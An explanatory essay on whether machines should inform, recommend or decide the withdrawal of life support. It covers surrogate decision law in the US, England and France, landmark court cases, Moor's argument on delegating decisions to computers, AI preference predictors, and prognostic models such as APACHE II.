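# Machines and the decision to withdraw life support: who should decide

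## Life support, surrogates and the parts of the decision a machine could take

Life support is treatment that keeps a patient alive by replacing a vital function. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe, dialysis replaces the work of failed kidneys, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) raise low blood pressure, and a feeding tube replaces eating. These treatments give the body time to recover. If it does not recover, or recovers so little that the people at the bedside doubt whether the patient would want to go on, someone has to decide whether to continue treatment. The patient can seldom take part, so doctors and relatives usually decide together. Researchers have proposed algorithms to help them decide and, in some versions, to represent the patient's wishes.

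Withdrawing life support means stopping it after it has begun, in the expectation that the patient will die; withholding it means never starting it. Most intensive care specialists and ethicists see no moral difference between the two, according to *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026), although doctors find withdrawal more disturbing. The paper cites a study of 5,021 patients aged 80 or over in 309 European intensive care units, in which 53.1% of patients whose doctors withheld some treatment died within 30 days, compared with 93.1% of those whose doctors withdrew treatment.

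### How a withdrawal proceeds

Doctors are usually the first to raise the question of limiting treatment. In *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units*, Denke, Jaschinski and colleagues (2022) screened 7,966 patients from 2015 and 2016 and found 967 whose treatment doctors had limited in some way. A doctor in the unit raised the question first in 80.4% of those cases, the family in 5.7%, the patient in 4%, and a nurse in one case. The most common main reason, in about a third of cases, was that the patient did not respond even to maximal treatment.

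The next stage is mostly conversation. American College of Critical Care Medicine guidelines, summarised by Sviri and colleagues, recommend a first family meeting within 24 to 48 hours of admission and regular meetings after that. The doctors explain the outlook, ask which states of health the patient would find acceptable and which intolerable, and recommend a course that fits the answers. If the outlook is too uncertain for that, they may propose a time-limited trial, in which the patient receives full treatment for a set period before doctors and family reassess. Among the German patients from whom doctors eventually withdrew treatment, half had spent more than three days in intensive care before their treatment was first limited.

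Once the decision to withdraw life support is made, staff turn to comfort. A 2016 Canadian consensus guideline recommends that they score pain, breathlessness and sedation on validated scales, adjust opiates and sedatives to match, and reduce ventilator support in steps. *Intensive End-of-Life Care* (2025) describes one hospital that adopted the guideline as a standard set of orders. *Intensive care clinicians’ experiences of palliative withdrawal of mechanical ventilation* (2025) compares the merits of two ways to withdraw a ventilator. In terminal weaning, clinicians lower the support gradually and the patient often dies with the tube still in place, which leaves time to adjust the drugs and time for the family. In terminal extubation, they stop the machine quickly and remove the tube, which spares everyone a drawn-out process but carries a higher risk of gasping and a blocked airway.

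"Pulling the plug" is a poor description of how life support is withdrawn. In a 2008 American study by Gerstel and colleagues, reviewed in *Cultural and socioeconomic determinants of family satisfaction with ICU care* (2026), withdrawal took more than a day for 271 of 584 patients. The ventilator is also not always the first treatment to be stopped. When the German doctors first limited treatment, they stopped vasopressors in 23.9% of patients and the ventilator in 9.1%.

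### Who speaks for the patient

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a decision about one's own treatment. Under Nebraska's Health Care Surrogacy Act, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, a capable person can understand and appreciate the consequences of a proposed decision, including its risks, benefits and alternatives, and can communicate the decision "in any manner". A patient who cannot speak but can reliably blink an answer may therefore still have capacity. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, a model statute for American states, makes explicit that a person may lack capacity for one decision and keep it for another.

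According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when a key decision has to be made. The share is much higher in intensive care, because illness or injury has left patients unconscious or confused, or doctors have sedated them to help them tolerate the ventilator. Only 12.9% of the German patients with limits on their treatment had capacity.

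When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate decides for them. The surrogate is either someone the patient appointed or, by law, the next of kin. An advance directive is a document that states a person's wishes about future treatment or names a surrogate. Most patients arrive without one. Among the German patients with treatment limits, 28.6% had a directive. Doctors had some information about the patient's wishes in 82.7% of these cases, nearly always from the family, but this did not always mean they knew what the patient wanted. Denke and colleagues found that doctors knew this in 58.7% of cases, a figure that also counts patients who died without any limit on treatment.

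Surrogates work to two standards. Under substituted judgment, they try to choose what the patient would have chosen. When nobody knows the patient's wishes, they fall back on best interests and try to choose what would be best for the patient. Substituted judgment matters so much because medicine often has no single best answer, and the choice then depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and outcomes, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Sviri and colleagues report that surrogates mispredict the patient's preference in about a third of cases, and that at least a third of surrogates experience stress, guilt or doubt, typically for months and sometimes for years. Proponents of algorithms start from these two findings.

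### Five parts and three roles

A hypothetical 61-year-old man is still in a coma and on a ventilator five days after a cardiac arrest. He has no advance directive. His wife believes he would want the doctors to stop treatment, but his son wants them to continue.

The family's decision has five parts, and a machine might do well at one of them and badly at another. First, somebody has to estimate whether the patient will wake, and in what condition. Second, somebody has to work out whether he would accept life in that condition. Third, somebody has to decide, though both answers are uncertain and the family disagrees. Fourth, if the decision is to stop life support, the staff must carry it out over hours or days, adjusting drugs as they go. Fifth, somebody has to answer for the decision afterwards to the son who asks why, and perhaps to a hospital board or a court.

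A machine can inform, recommend or decide in any of these parts. It informs when it supplies a fact or an estimate without proposing a course of action. It recommends when it proposes a course that a person may take or refuse. It decides when its output takes effect without a person choosing.

| Part | The machine informs | The machine recommends | The machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating recovery | Shows how often similar patients woke | Advises treating the outlook as poor, or repeating the tests first | Fixes the prognosis that everyone must work from |
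| Working out his wishes | Finds what he once wrote about illness or dependence | Advises the family to assume that he would refuse long-term ventilation | Settles what counts as his wish, over wife and son |
| Deciding | Sets out the options and their likely results | Advises stopping, or a further trial of some days | Orders the ventilator stopped or continued |
| Carrying the decision out | Tracks signs of breathlessness | Suggests the next dose or ventilator setting | Adjusts both by itself |
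| Answering for it | Keeps a log of who saw what and who chose | No such role | No such role |

A system meant to inform a decision can easily end up recommending one. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, gives an example of how an "AI surrogate", a system that infers what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, might explain its output. The message cites earlier notes in which the patient preferred comfort to ventilation, puts the probability that comfort care fits the patient's wishes at 90%, and offers to show the evidence. This estimate is also described as a recommendation, and a wife reading it at the bedside may find it hard to treat the number as just information.

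### Moor on ability, power and standards

The philosopher James Moor drew a distinction that applies here in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), when his best examples were a program that played draughts and another that advised on infections. He was answering the objection that computers do not make decisions because people merely use them to decide. Moor argued that this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Ability means being able to analyse a situation, evaluate the options and select one. Power means being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Many people might be able to make an American president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. People can also delegate that power to a computer, and Moor wanted them to recognise that they delegate control when they do.

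The distinction matters in the case of the man of 61 because ability and power are easy to confuse. An algorithm that predicted his wishes better than his wife can would be more able than she is at that one task, but it would take a further argument to show that it should hold the power to decide.

Moor treats ability as a matter of evidence, and the kind of evidence that is useful depends on the standard. Under clear standards, people can classify every decision as correct or incorrect, so someone who routinely picks winning horses can show ability without giving reasons. Under fuzzy standards, some decisions can't be classified this way, such as choosing a career or grading a student, and their justification matters more. Moor's medical example was MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules that recommended antibiotics and could explain how it reached its conclusions. Experts found its recommendations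 acceptable in 75% of cases, and in some cases they disagreed among themselves about the correct answer.

Of the five parts, estimating recovery comes closest to having a clear standard. Doctors can check a forecast against whether the man wakes, and anyone can inspect the record of a prognostic model that has made thousands of such forecasts. But people disagree about what counts as a good recovery, and if doctors withdraw treatment because of a forecast, nobody learns whether it was right. Carrying out the decision also has fairly clear standards, at least for comfort, since staff can score breathlessness and pain as they go.

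Researchers can test how well an algorithm predicts patients' wishes by asking people with capacity what they would choose and counting how often it guesses the answer. At the bedside, no one can ask the man, so no one can check the prediction. The reasons behind it then matter a good deal, and a remark that his wife and son both remember may deserve more trust than a percentage. Wishes also change. Sviri and colleagues cite a study of outpatients with advanced heart, lung or kidney disease, more than a third of whom changed their preference about resuscitation or ventilation at least once within a year.

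Deciding whether to withdraw life support falls almost entirely under fuzzy standards, so the end of Moor's paper is relevant. He considered three rules for keeping decisions from computers and rejected them all as general rules. The first would reserve for humans any decision they want to make, but Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting a computer decide if its diagnoses and treatments saved many lives. The second would reserve for humans any decision they make more competently, but some work is so dangerous or dull that it is worth losing a little competence to hand it over. The third would forbid computers from making any decision that humans cannot override. Moor objected with the example of computer-driven cars whose accident rate soared whenever people took the wheel. The one prohibition he kept was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which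 of them comes first.

So Moor did not bar machines from decisions merely because they were matters of life and death. However, his examples of basic values include promoting human life and decreasing suffering, which often conflict in decisions to withdraw life support. If the man of 61 had made clear how he ranked survival against dependence, a machine could apply his ranking. Otherwise, whoever decides must supply the ranking, and a machine that did so would come close to what Moor ruled out. This stretches his argument somewhat, since he was thinking of humanity's ultimate norms and not one patient's. But cases without a known ranking appear to be common. In the German figures, doctors did not know what the patient wanted in 41.3% of cases.

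Neither standard covers responsibility for the decision, because taking responsibility is not a choice that someone gets right or wrong. Moor left that responsibility with people. A computer that is not a person may cause an outcome, but it bears no moral or legal responsibility, and nobody can sue it. The people who delegate a decision therefore have to keep asking what the computer is competent to do, how anyone has demonstrated that, and why a computer is better than a human in this situation. Moor feared that economic pressure would discourage them from asking.

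### What exists so far

In October 2025 Ahmad, of the University of Washington and its Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, wrote that AI surrogates had not yet entered clinical practice because of their ethical and technical limitations. He would use them only as "decision aids, not decision makers", with clinicians and an ethics body reviewing every recommendation, and he holds, like Moor, that they cannot bear moral responsibility. He also wants developers to treat a wrong recommendation for a do-not-resuscitate order (an instruction not to attempt to restart the heart) as a worse error than a wrong recommendation to continue treatment, because the first may lead to the patient dying against his or her will, while doctors and family can still revisit the second. Ahmad calls for tests in simulation before any real use, and accepts that the evidence may count against using such systems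 at all.

The most ambitious design was still a proposal in May 2026. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, described it as a language model adjusted to one patient's digital footprint to simulate that patient's likely choices. Researchers have got further with systems that talk to people who can still answer. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried a prototype that would act as a person's advocate in planning future care, and found 86.7% agreement with it in workshops with 15 people.

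Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) came closer to hospital use in *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*. Their voice system asked emergency patients five questions about their values; 49 of 55 finished the conversation and 46 found the system acceptable. The system collects patients' wishes but plays no part in the rest of the decision, so it could have helped the man of 61 only before his heart stopped. It also made mistakes that a patient with capacity has some chance of catching. It once invented a piece of medical information, twice got stuck repeating a question, and sometimes misjudged the patient's emotional state.

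## Establishing who has the authority to decide

Nobody else has the authority to accept or refuse treatment for a patient who has capacity, so someone must first establish that the patient lacks it. Under the Uniform Law Commission's model act, one doctor or psychologist can make that finding, but only after examining the patient at the time. Relatives and surrogates may not make it. If the patient objects, a second professional normally has to confirm the finding. If the patient is asking to stay on life support, withdrawal requires a court's decision, even when two professionals have found that the patient lacks capacity. Under the act, a patient who can communicate a decision only with technological assistance still has capacity.

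### From the directive to the next of kin

American statutes then set an order of priority, starting with the patient's own instructions. Under the model act these can be written or spoken, and whoever decides must follow them, along with any other wishes of the patient that the decision-maker knows or can reasonably find out. Instructions often fail because they do not fit the situation. A man who wrote "no ventilator" at 50 may have been thinking of permanent dependence, not of four days on one after an operation. The commission's standard form therefore covers goals and values as well as treatments, and people can use it to let their agent depart from the instructions. Without that permission, the agent must follow them even if another course seems better.

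The next decision-maker is the agent the patient has appointed in a power of attorney for health care. Appointing an agent takes less understanding than choosing a treatment, so a patient who cannot weigh the risks of dialysis may still be able to name a daughter as agent. People can also name alternates in case the agent dies, refuses or cannot be reached, or in case of divorce, since filing for it normally cancels a spouse's appointment.

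If the patient has no agent, and no guardian with power over medical decisions, authority passes to a default surrogate. Utah was the second state, after Delaware, to enact the revised act, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025). The Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, gives priority to any adult the patient has chosen for the task, even informally, then to the spouse, and then to adult children and parents, who rank equally. A live-in partner, siblings, grandchildren and grandparents come later, and eventually friends who have shown special care for the patient and know his or her values. The surrogate's decision takes effect without a judge's approval.

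A minority of states let the doctor choose among possible surrogates. The commission rejected that approach, partly because research suggests that most Americans would pick a spouse first and a child second. It also wanted surrogates to act as a check on doctors, which they could hardly do if doctors could pick the relative who agreed with them.

Rank settles many family disagreements, because a child has no vote while a spouse is available and willing to decide. When relatives of equal rank disagree, the doctor follows the majority of those who have given their views. If they split evenly, the doctor seeks out others of the same rank. If the tie remains, the state's other law on incapacitated patients applies. Doctors can also pass over a surrogate who will not or cannot follow the patient's wishes, and a patient who has lost capacity can still veto a particular relative.

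The model act limits surrogates' power over disabled people who have used a ventilator or feeding tube for years without objecting, and for whom it is ordinary care. A surrogate may not have such treatment stopped if it is keeping the person alive, unless the person expressly authorised this or has suffered a major decline with no expected recovery. Even after such a decline, the surrogate may not have it stopped if there is any sign that the person wants it.

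### Patients with nobody to speak for them

Some patients who can't make their own decisions have nobody to decide for them. *Expediting Discharge for Unrepresented Hospital Patients*, a fact sheet for Maryland legislators, estimates that there are between 70,000 and 300,000 such patients in the United States. In *Statement in Support of H.B. 1323*, Pope (2026) gave the same legislators a 2020 policy statement on these patients in intensive care, which he had written with colleagues for the American Thoracic Society and the American Geriatrics Society. The policy statement cites two studies, both nearly 20 years old, in which unrepresented patients made up 16% of admissions and 5% of deaths respectively. Most of these patients receive too much treatment, since doctors fear liability for stopping, but some receive too little because nobody is there to object.

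The societies want hospitals to search hard before concluding that a patient has nobody. Staff can go through personal effects, look on social media, ask neighbours or even hire a private investigator. If the search fails, who decides depends on the state. By the societies' count in 2020, the attending doctor could decide alone in five states, including Oregon and Connecticut. Arizona required a second doctor, Alabama an ethics committee and New York a court. Utah now lets the hospital designate a doctor who is not treating the patient, if its ethics committee approves the choice.

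The societies recommended a committee of three to five people from outside the treating team, including a doctor, a nurse and someone who is neither, even where state law requires less. They argued that doctors vary widely in what they consider appropriate, and that a doctor who need not explain a decision to anyone has less reason to think it through. Committees are slower than a single doctor but probably much faster than a court. In Maryland, hospitals must have a court appoint a guardian before any non-emergency treatment of these patients, which routinely takes weeks or months, according to the Maryland Healthcare Ethics Committee Network's *Report of the Working Group on Alternatives to Guardianship* (2025). The Maryland General Assembly's *Health Care Decisions Act* (2026), a bill that had a House hearing in March 2026, proposed using hospital surrogate committees instead.

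### What the American cases settled

Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing in 1975 and fell into a coma from which she never emerged. Her father asked to have her respirator removed. The trial judge refused to make him guardian of her person, believing that anguish would distort his decisions. The New Jersey Supreme Court, in *In Re Quinlan* (1976), disagreed and appointed him. It also ruled that her doctors could withdraw life support without civil or criminal liability if the guardian and family agreed, the doctors saw no reasonable possibility of her returning to a "cognitive, sapient state", and a hospital ethics committee concurred. The judges thought that routine applications to a court would be "impossibly cumbersome".

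The committee's task in *Quinlan* was to confirm the prognosis, which the court called the focal point of the decision. Karen Quinlan never recovered from her vegetative state, as predicted, but she turned out not to need the respirator. Religion Unplugged's *50 Years After Quinlan* recounts that her doctors took it away for longer and longer periods until she could breathe on her own. She lived until 1985.

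A car crash in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, in which a person has reflexes but shows no sign of awareness. Her parents asked a Missouri hospital to stop tube feeding. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally", but Missouri's highest court found the remark unreliable. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court majority held that a state may require clear and convincing evidence of the patient's own wishes instead of accepting the judgment of close relatives. It reasoned, much as Ahmad does about AI surrogates, that only a mistaken withdrawal is irreversible. The ruling does not require states to set this standard. After more friends came forward with recollections, a Missouri judge allowed the withdrawal, and Cruzan died in December 1990.

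Terri Schiavo's husband and parents all loved her but could not agree on what she would have wanted. She had been in a vegetative state since a cardiac arrest in 1990. Her husband was her guardian, but he asked the trial court to decide in his place. In *Guardianship of Schiavo* (2001), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal accepted that a court could act as surrogate in this way. It said the default must favour life, but found that a few oral remarks she had made to friends and family, with other evidence about her, were clear and convincing enough for withdrawal. Florida's legislature then passed a law that let the governor have her feeding tube reinserted, but the state's supreme court struck it down. In March 2005 Congress allowed her parents to take the case to federal court. The federal judges declined to intervene, and she died on 31 March.

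The Schiavo case showed how little the order of priority helps once a family goes to court. On most lists a husband outranks parents, yet this family fought for seven years. The case did not change the standard of proof, which the Florida Supreme Court had already set in *In Re Guardianship of Browning* (1990).

### England and France

Under English law, a doctor must justify giving treatment to a patient who cannot consent, and the only justification is that the treatment is in the patient's best interests. If ventilation is no longer in the patient's best interests, continuing it is unlawful. Relatives have no authority to consent to or refuse treatment unless the patient gave it to them in a lasting power of attorney, but doctors must consult them, chiefly about what the patient would have wanted.

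In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords held that tube feeding was medical treatment which doctors could lawfully stop. Tony Bland had been in a vegetative state since the crush at Hillsborough football stadium in 1989. The judges recommended that doctors bring similar cases to court, and for 25 years many people took this for a legal requirement. The UK Supreme Court held in *An NHS Trust and others v Y* (2018) that going to court had only ever been good practice. Mr Y was a man in his fifties whose brain was badly damaged by a cardiac arrest. His doctors, wife and children all agreed that feeding should stop, and in such a case nobody needs to go to court. An application to court "can and should be made" if the decision is finely balanced, doctors differ, or someone with an interest in the patient's welfare disagrees. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme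 Court confirms that no need to go to court*, the ruling covers every form of life support.

In France the doctor in charge decides, after formally consulting the care team, at least one outside doctor and the family. Vincent Lambert, a nurse, suffered severe brain damage in a road accident in 2008. In 2013 his doctor stopped tube feeding with his wife's agreement, but without properly involving his parents, and a court ordered the hospital to resume. A second, fuller consultation led to the same decision. France's highest administrative court upheld that decision in 2014, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the right to life in 2015. The UK Supreme Court read the European ruling as having no objection in principle to a doctor making this decision without a mandatory court hearing, as long as the country has a legal framework, takes account of the patient's wishes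 and the views of those close to him, and keeps the courts available. Lambert died in July 2019 after four more years of litigation, during which another doctor repeated the whole procedure and the courts lifted a last-minute order to resume feeding.

| | American model act | England | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's advance refusal | Binds the surrogate | Binds doctors if written, signed, witnessed and applicable | Binds doctors unless clearly unsuited to the situation |
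| Person the patient appointed | Decides | Decides, if the document expressly covers life support | Reports the patient's wishes |
| Other relatives | The highest-ranking decides | Doctors consult them | Doctors consult them |
| Nobody available | Left to each state | Doctors consult an independent advocate | Doctors decide after consulting colleagues |
| Lasting dispute | Majority of equals, then other state law | Court of Protection | Courts review the doctor's decision |

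The patient's own wishes count heavily in all three systems. They differ most when those wishes are uncertain. In the United States, a patient's wife then makes the decision unless somebody challenges her, while in England and France she gives evidence about what he would have wanted but does not decide.

### Infants and others who never had settled wishes

An infant has no past wishes to honour, and neither does an adult who has had a severe cognitive disability since birth, so decisions for both are usually based on their best interests. Parents normally decide for a child, but *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes a widely accepted limit: parents may not make choices that would foreseeably cause serious harm. When parents and doctors in England cannot agree, a judge decides. In 2017, the courts allowed a hospital to withdraw ventilation from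 the baby Charlie Gard against his parents' wishes.

A child may also have no legal parent who is able to decide. Earp (2022), in *Meta-surrogate decision making and artificial intelligence*, discusses "Baby T", a premature newborn on life support. A woman had carried the baby for a male couple, who had no standing to decide about life support until a court made them the legal parents. Until then the decisions were hers, but she was unconscious after a brain haemorrhage.

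Older children are a harder case because they have views but don't always have the capacity to decide. Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure, refused a transplant at about 12, later changed her mind, and at 18 was glad that she had. Wilkinson and colleagues consider whether an algorithm could predict such changes of mind. They conclude that predicted future preferences cannot support the kind of substituted judgment used for adults, which respects the choices of someone who was once autonomous. At most, the prediction would be one more consideration in judging the child's best interests.

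### Whether a machine could hold the authority

None of the surrogate laws described so far mentions artificial intelligence, but their definitions exclude it. Under the model act, an agent or default surrogate must be an "individual", meaning an adult or an emancipated minor. A guardian can be a "person", a wider term that includes companies, charities and public agencies. An organisation might therefore hold the authority and use software to exercise it, but the software itself is not a legal entity. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising an artificial intelligence as a legal person. In England, only an individual aged 18 or over can hold a power of attorney for medical decisions. A machine could not serve as the doctor either. Nebraska's *Health Care Surrogacy Act*, for example, defines a physician as a natural person with a licence.

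The model act's duties for surrogates, like its definitions, fit a machine poorly. A surrogate owes the patient loyalty, reasonable care and prudence, and must put the patient's wishes ahead of his or her own. A court can hold a human surrogate, such as a daughter, to these duties, but with a program it could hold only the makers or users to them, which raises separate questions of liability.

European law approaches the matter through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are narrower for health data, requiring either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A patient in a coma cannot consent, but might have done so in advance. Britain relaxed its version of the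 rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept strict conditions for health data.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. That word leaves a large gap, because a doctor who reads and approves a machine's recommendation has taken part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender then "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a hospital that routinely followed a machine's probability estimates might infringe Article 22 even if a doctor signed every order. No court has yet applied the ruling to life support.

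The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates the design of such systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. As adopted, the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026 to a list of high-risk uses that includes emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, following a European Commission proposal of November 2025. A program that forecasts survival would normally count as a medical device. One that forecasts a patient's wishes is harder to classify because it doesn't predict the course of a disease, and it could conceivably escape the strictest rules.

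Many of the laws on AI in medicine that American states have passed since 2024 concern insurance. Despite its name, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (2024) governs health insurers rather than bedside care. It allows only a licensed professional, not an algorithm, to deny coverage for care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law with a similar aim took effect in July 2026. These laws determine who may refuse to pay for a ventilator, which is a separate decision from whether to switch it off.

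The laws on treatment are fewer and looser. Since September 2025, Texas has let practitioners use AI in diagnosis and treatment if they stay within their licence, review what it produces and tell the patient. Illinois went further in 2025 and barred AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own, but only in psychotherapy. None of these laws explicitly reserves the withdrawal of life support to a physician. Older laws on who may practise medicine and who may be a surrogate keep machines from ordering it.

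A prediction could still gain legal weight through the people who hold authority. The model act's definition of an instruction does not appear to stop a patient from writing "follow the predictor", and an agent would then have to take that seriously. The act also requires surrogates to follow wishes that are "reasonably ascertainable", so if predictors became accurate and cheap, a son might argue that his mother, acting as surrogate, had a duty to consult one. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) lists the legal implications among the questions that still need research.

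The American cases suggest that judges would be wary of a machine's prediction of what a patient would want. In the Schiavo case, an expert testified about surveys in which most people said they would not want treatment to go on indefinitely without hope of a cure. The appeal judges doubted that this was relevant, and were satisfied only because the trial judge had not given it undue weight. A predictor that relies on what similar people say they want would produce the same kind of evidence in a more precise form. Judges might be more willing to accept a predictor built on the patient's own messages, though Missouri's judges were unwilling to rely even on what Nancy Cruzan had said to her housemate.

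### The man of 61 in Utah and in England

In Utah, the wife of the man in a coma has the authority to decide. He left no directive, and assuming he never chose anyone to decide for him, she ranks first and their son has no vote. She must decide as he would have wanted, as far as she can find out, and she can have the ventilator stopped without a judge's approval. The son's best course is to show that she is ignoring his father's wishes. If the doctor reasonably agrees, authority can pass to the next rank, where the son would share it with any surviving parent of his father. He can also go to court. Either of them could cite a preference predictor, but the wife could disregard it if she had good reason to think it wrong.

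In Utah the wife could overrule her son's objection, but in England neither of them decides. The consultant has to judge whether ventilation is still in the man's best interests, and must ask his wife and son what he would have wanted. If they all agreed, the doctors could withdraw treatment without a hearing, as in the case of Mr Y. While the son objects, the hospital should apply to the Court of Protection and keep the man on the ventilator until a judge has ruled. The judge could consider a predictor's estimate as evidence of the man's wishes, alongside testimony from his wife and son.

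## Estimating the chance of recovery

The person who decides for the 61-year-old man, who would be his wife in Utah and the consultant in England, first needs to know how likely he is to wake. Doctors judge this from experience and tests on his brain, and sometimes use a prognostic model, a score or algorithm that estimates a patient's chance of survival or recovery.

### From measurements to a probability

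To build a prognostic model, researchers take the records of past patients whose outcomes they know and look for the weights that best link measurements to outcomes. For a new patient, the model adds up the weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability. APACHE II, which William Knaus and colleagues published in 1985, is simple enough to work through by hand. The name stands for Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation. The model gives points for the worst values of 12 measurements in the first 24 hours of intensive care, including blood pressure and depth of coma, and adds points for age and chronic illness. The total can run from 0 to 71. Leaving aside an extra term for emergency surgery, this formula turns the score into R, the risk of dying in hospital:

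ln(R / (1 − R)) = −3.517 + 0.146 × score + weight for the diagnosis

For a patient admitted after a cardiac arrest, the weight is 0.393. If the 61-year-old man scored 25 on his first day, the right-hand side of the equation is 0.526 and his risk of death is 63%. With a score of 30, his risk would be 78%. Newer models replace the simple sum with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, which can pick up combinations of measurements, but they also produce a probability.

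A risk of 63% means that about 63 of every 100 similar patients died in hospital. Nobody can tell from this figure whether this man will survive. The family mainly wants to know whether he will wake, and the figure doesn't measure that, since some patients leave hospital alive without ever waking.

Researchers judge such models on discrimination and calibration. A model with good discrimination ranks patients correctly. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who recovered had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A model with good calibration gives correct probabilities, so if it gives 200 patients a 5% chance, about ten recover. Halving every forecast would leave the AUC unchanged, but a patient with a real chance of 10% would appear to have 5%. Calibration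 matters more to the man's wife, because she is not ranking patients. Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025).

### APACHE, Riyadh and SUPPORT

Knaus's team developed APACHE to compare groups of patients. A hospital may have a high death rate because it admits sicker people, and APACHE allowed researchers to correct for that. The score is still in use. In *Treatment-Limiting Decisions in Neurointensive Care* (2026), a study of 694 patients, the 124 from whom doctors withdrew life support had higher APACHE II scores than the others.

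René Chang and colleagues, working in Riyadh in the 1980s, applied the score to individuals. Their computer program recalculated the score every day, adjusted it for organ failure, tracked its trend and picked out patients it predicted would die. When the program reached London hospitals, British newspapers presented it as a computer that would choose who dies. Its defenders replied that doctors would still decide, and that the program could spare dying people useless treatment. A study at Guy's Hospital, published in 1994, found that most of the patients the program predicted would die did die, but a few survived. Its forecasts were respectable, but the survivors showed that it was a poor tool for identifying hopeless cases.

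SUPPORT, a large American trial published in 1995, found that giving doctors computer forecasts may not change how they treat patients. In its first phase, which observed 4,301 seriously ill patients, only 47% of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. The second phase enrolled 4,804 patients at five teaching hospitals. Doctors in the intervention group received forecasts of survival over six months and of severe disability at two months, while specially trained nurses talked to patients and families and reported their wishes. These doctors wrote do-not-resuscitate orders no earlier than those in the control group and understood their patients' wishes no better. Their patients had as much pain and spent as many days in intensive care, in a coma or on a ventilator before they died. Hospitals used as many resources for both groups.

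A recent study of brain monitoring had a similar result. *Changes in diagnostic and care trajectories following use of continuous EEG monitoring* reports that doctors could identify a poor prognosis in a further 12.2% of patients after hospitals introduced continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Patients' care and its cost did not change overall. Neither study shows that forecasts are harmless, because doctors in both were free to ignore the information. A hospital that writes a cut-off into its protocol requires doctors to act on it.

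### What doctors can predict after a cardiac arrest

The European guidelines of 2025 use a checklist that needs no machine learning. It applies to patients who are still in a coma, with little or no movement in response to pain, at least 72 hours after their heart restarted. Doctors look for six signs:

- neither the pupils nor the corneas react
- the brain's cortex does not respond when doctors stimulate a nerve in each arm
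- the EEG is flat, or flat with brief bursts of activity
- the whole body jerks continuously for more than 30 minutes within the first 72 hours
- the blood contains a high level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release
- a scan shows widespread brain damage

If at least two of these signs are present, a poor outcome is likely. Benghanem, Pruvost-Robieux and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest*, found that each sign had a false-positive rate of 0% in most studies, meaning that no patient who recovered well had shown it. But the signs miss many patients. Only about 20% of those with a poor outcome lose both reflexes, and 30% to 65% lack the cortical response. The checklist identifies 50% to 60% of patients as very likely to have a poor outcome. Even when doctors also look for signs of a good outcome, the outcome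 remains uncertain for 20% to 30% of patients.

Machine learning might help earlier, or with patients whose outlook is uncertain. Bamodu, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable machine learning for neurological outcome prediction in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest survivors*, trained a model on 1,050 comatose patients from 22 South Korean hospitals. It uses 18 facts known by the time the heart restarts, such as age, heart rhythm, the dose of adrenaline and how long resuscitation took. They then tested it, without retraining, on 393 patients in Taiwan. The AUC fell from 0.925 to 0.852, which is still good. But at the cut-off the team had fixed in advance, the model correctly predicted recovery for only 61.7% of the Taiwanese patients who recovered well, down from 83.5% in South Korea.

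The Taiwanese model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.129, while giving every patient the average chance would have scored about 0.178. The result most relevant to withdrawal is that one of the 90 patients given less than a 5% chance of recovering well did so. With so few patients, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. These numbers support Bamodu and colleagues' statement that the model should not inform decisions to withdraw treatment.

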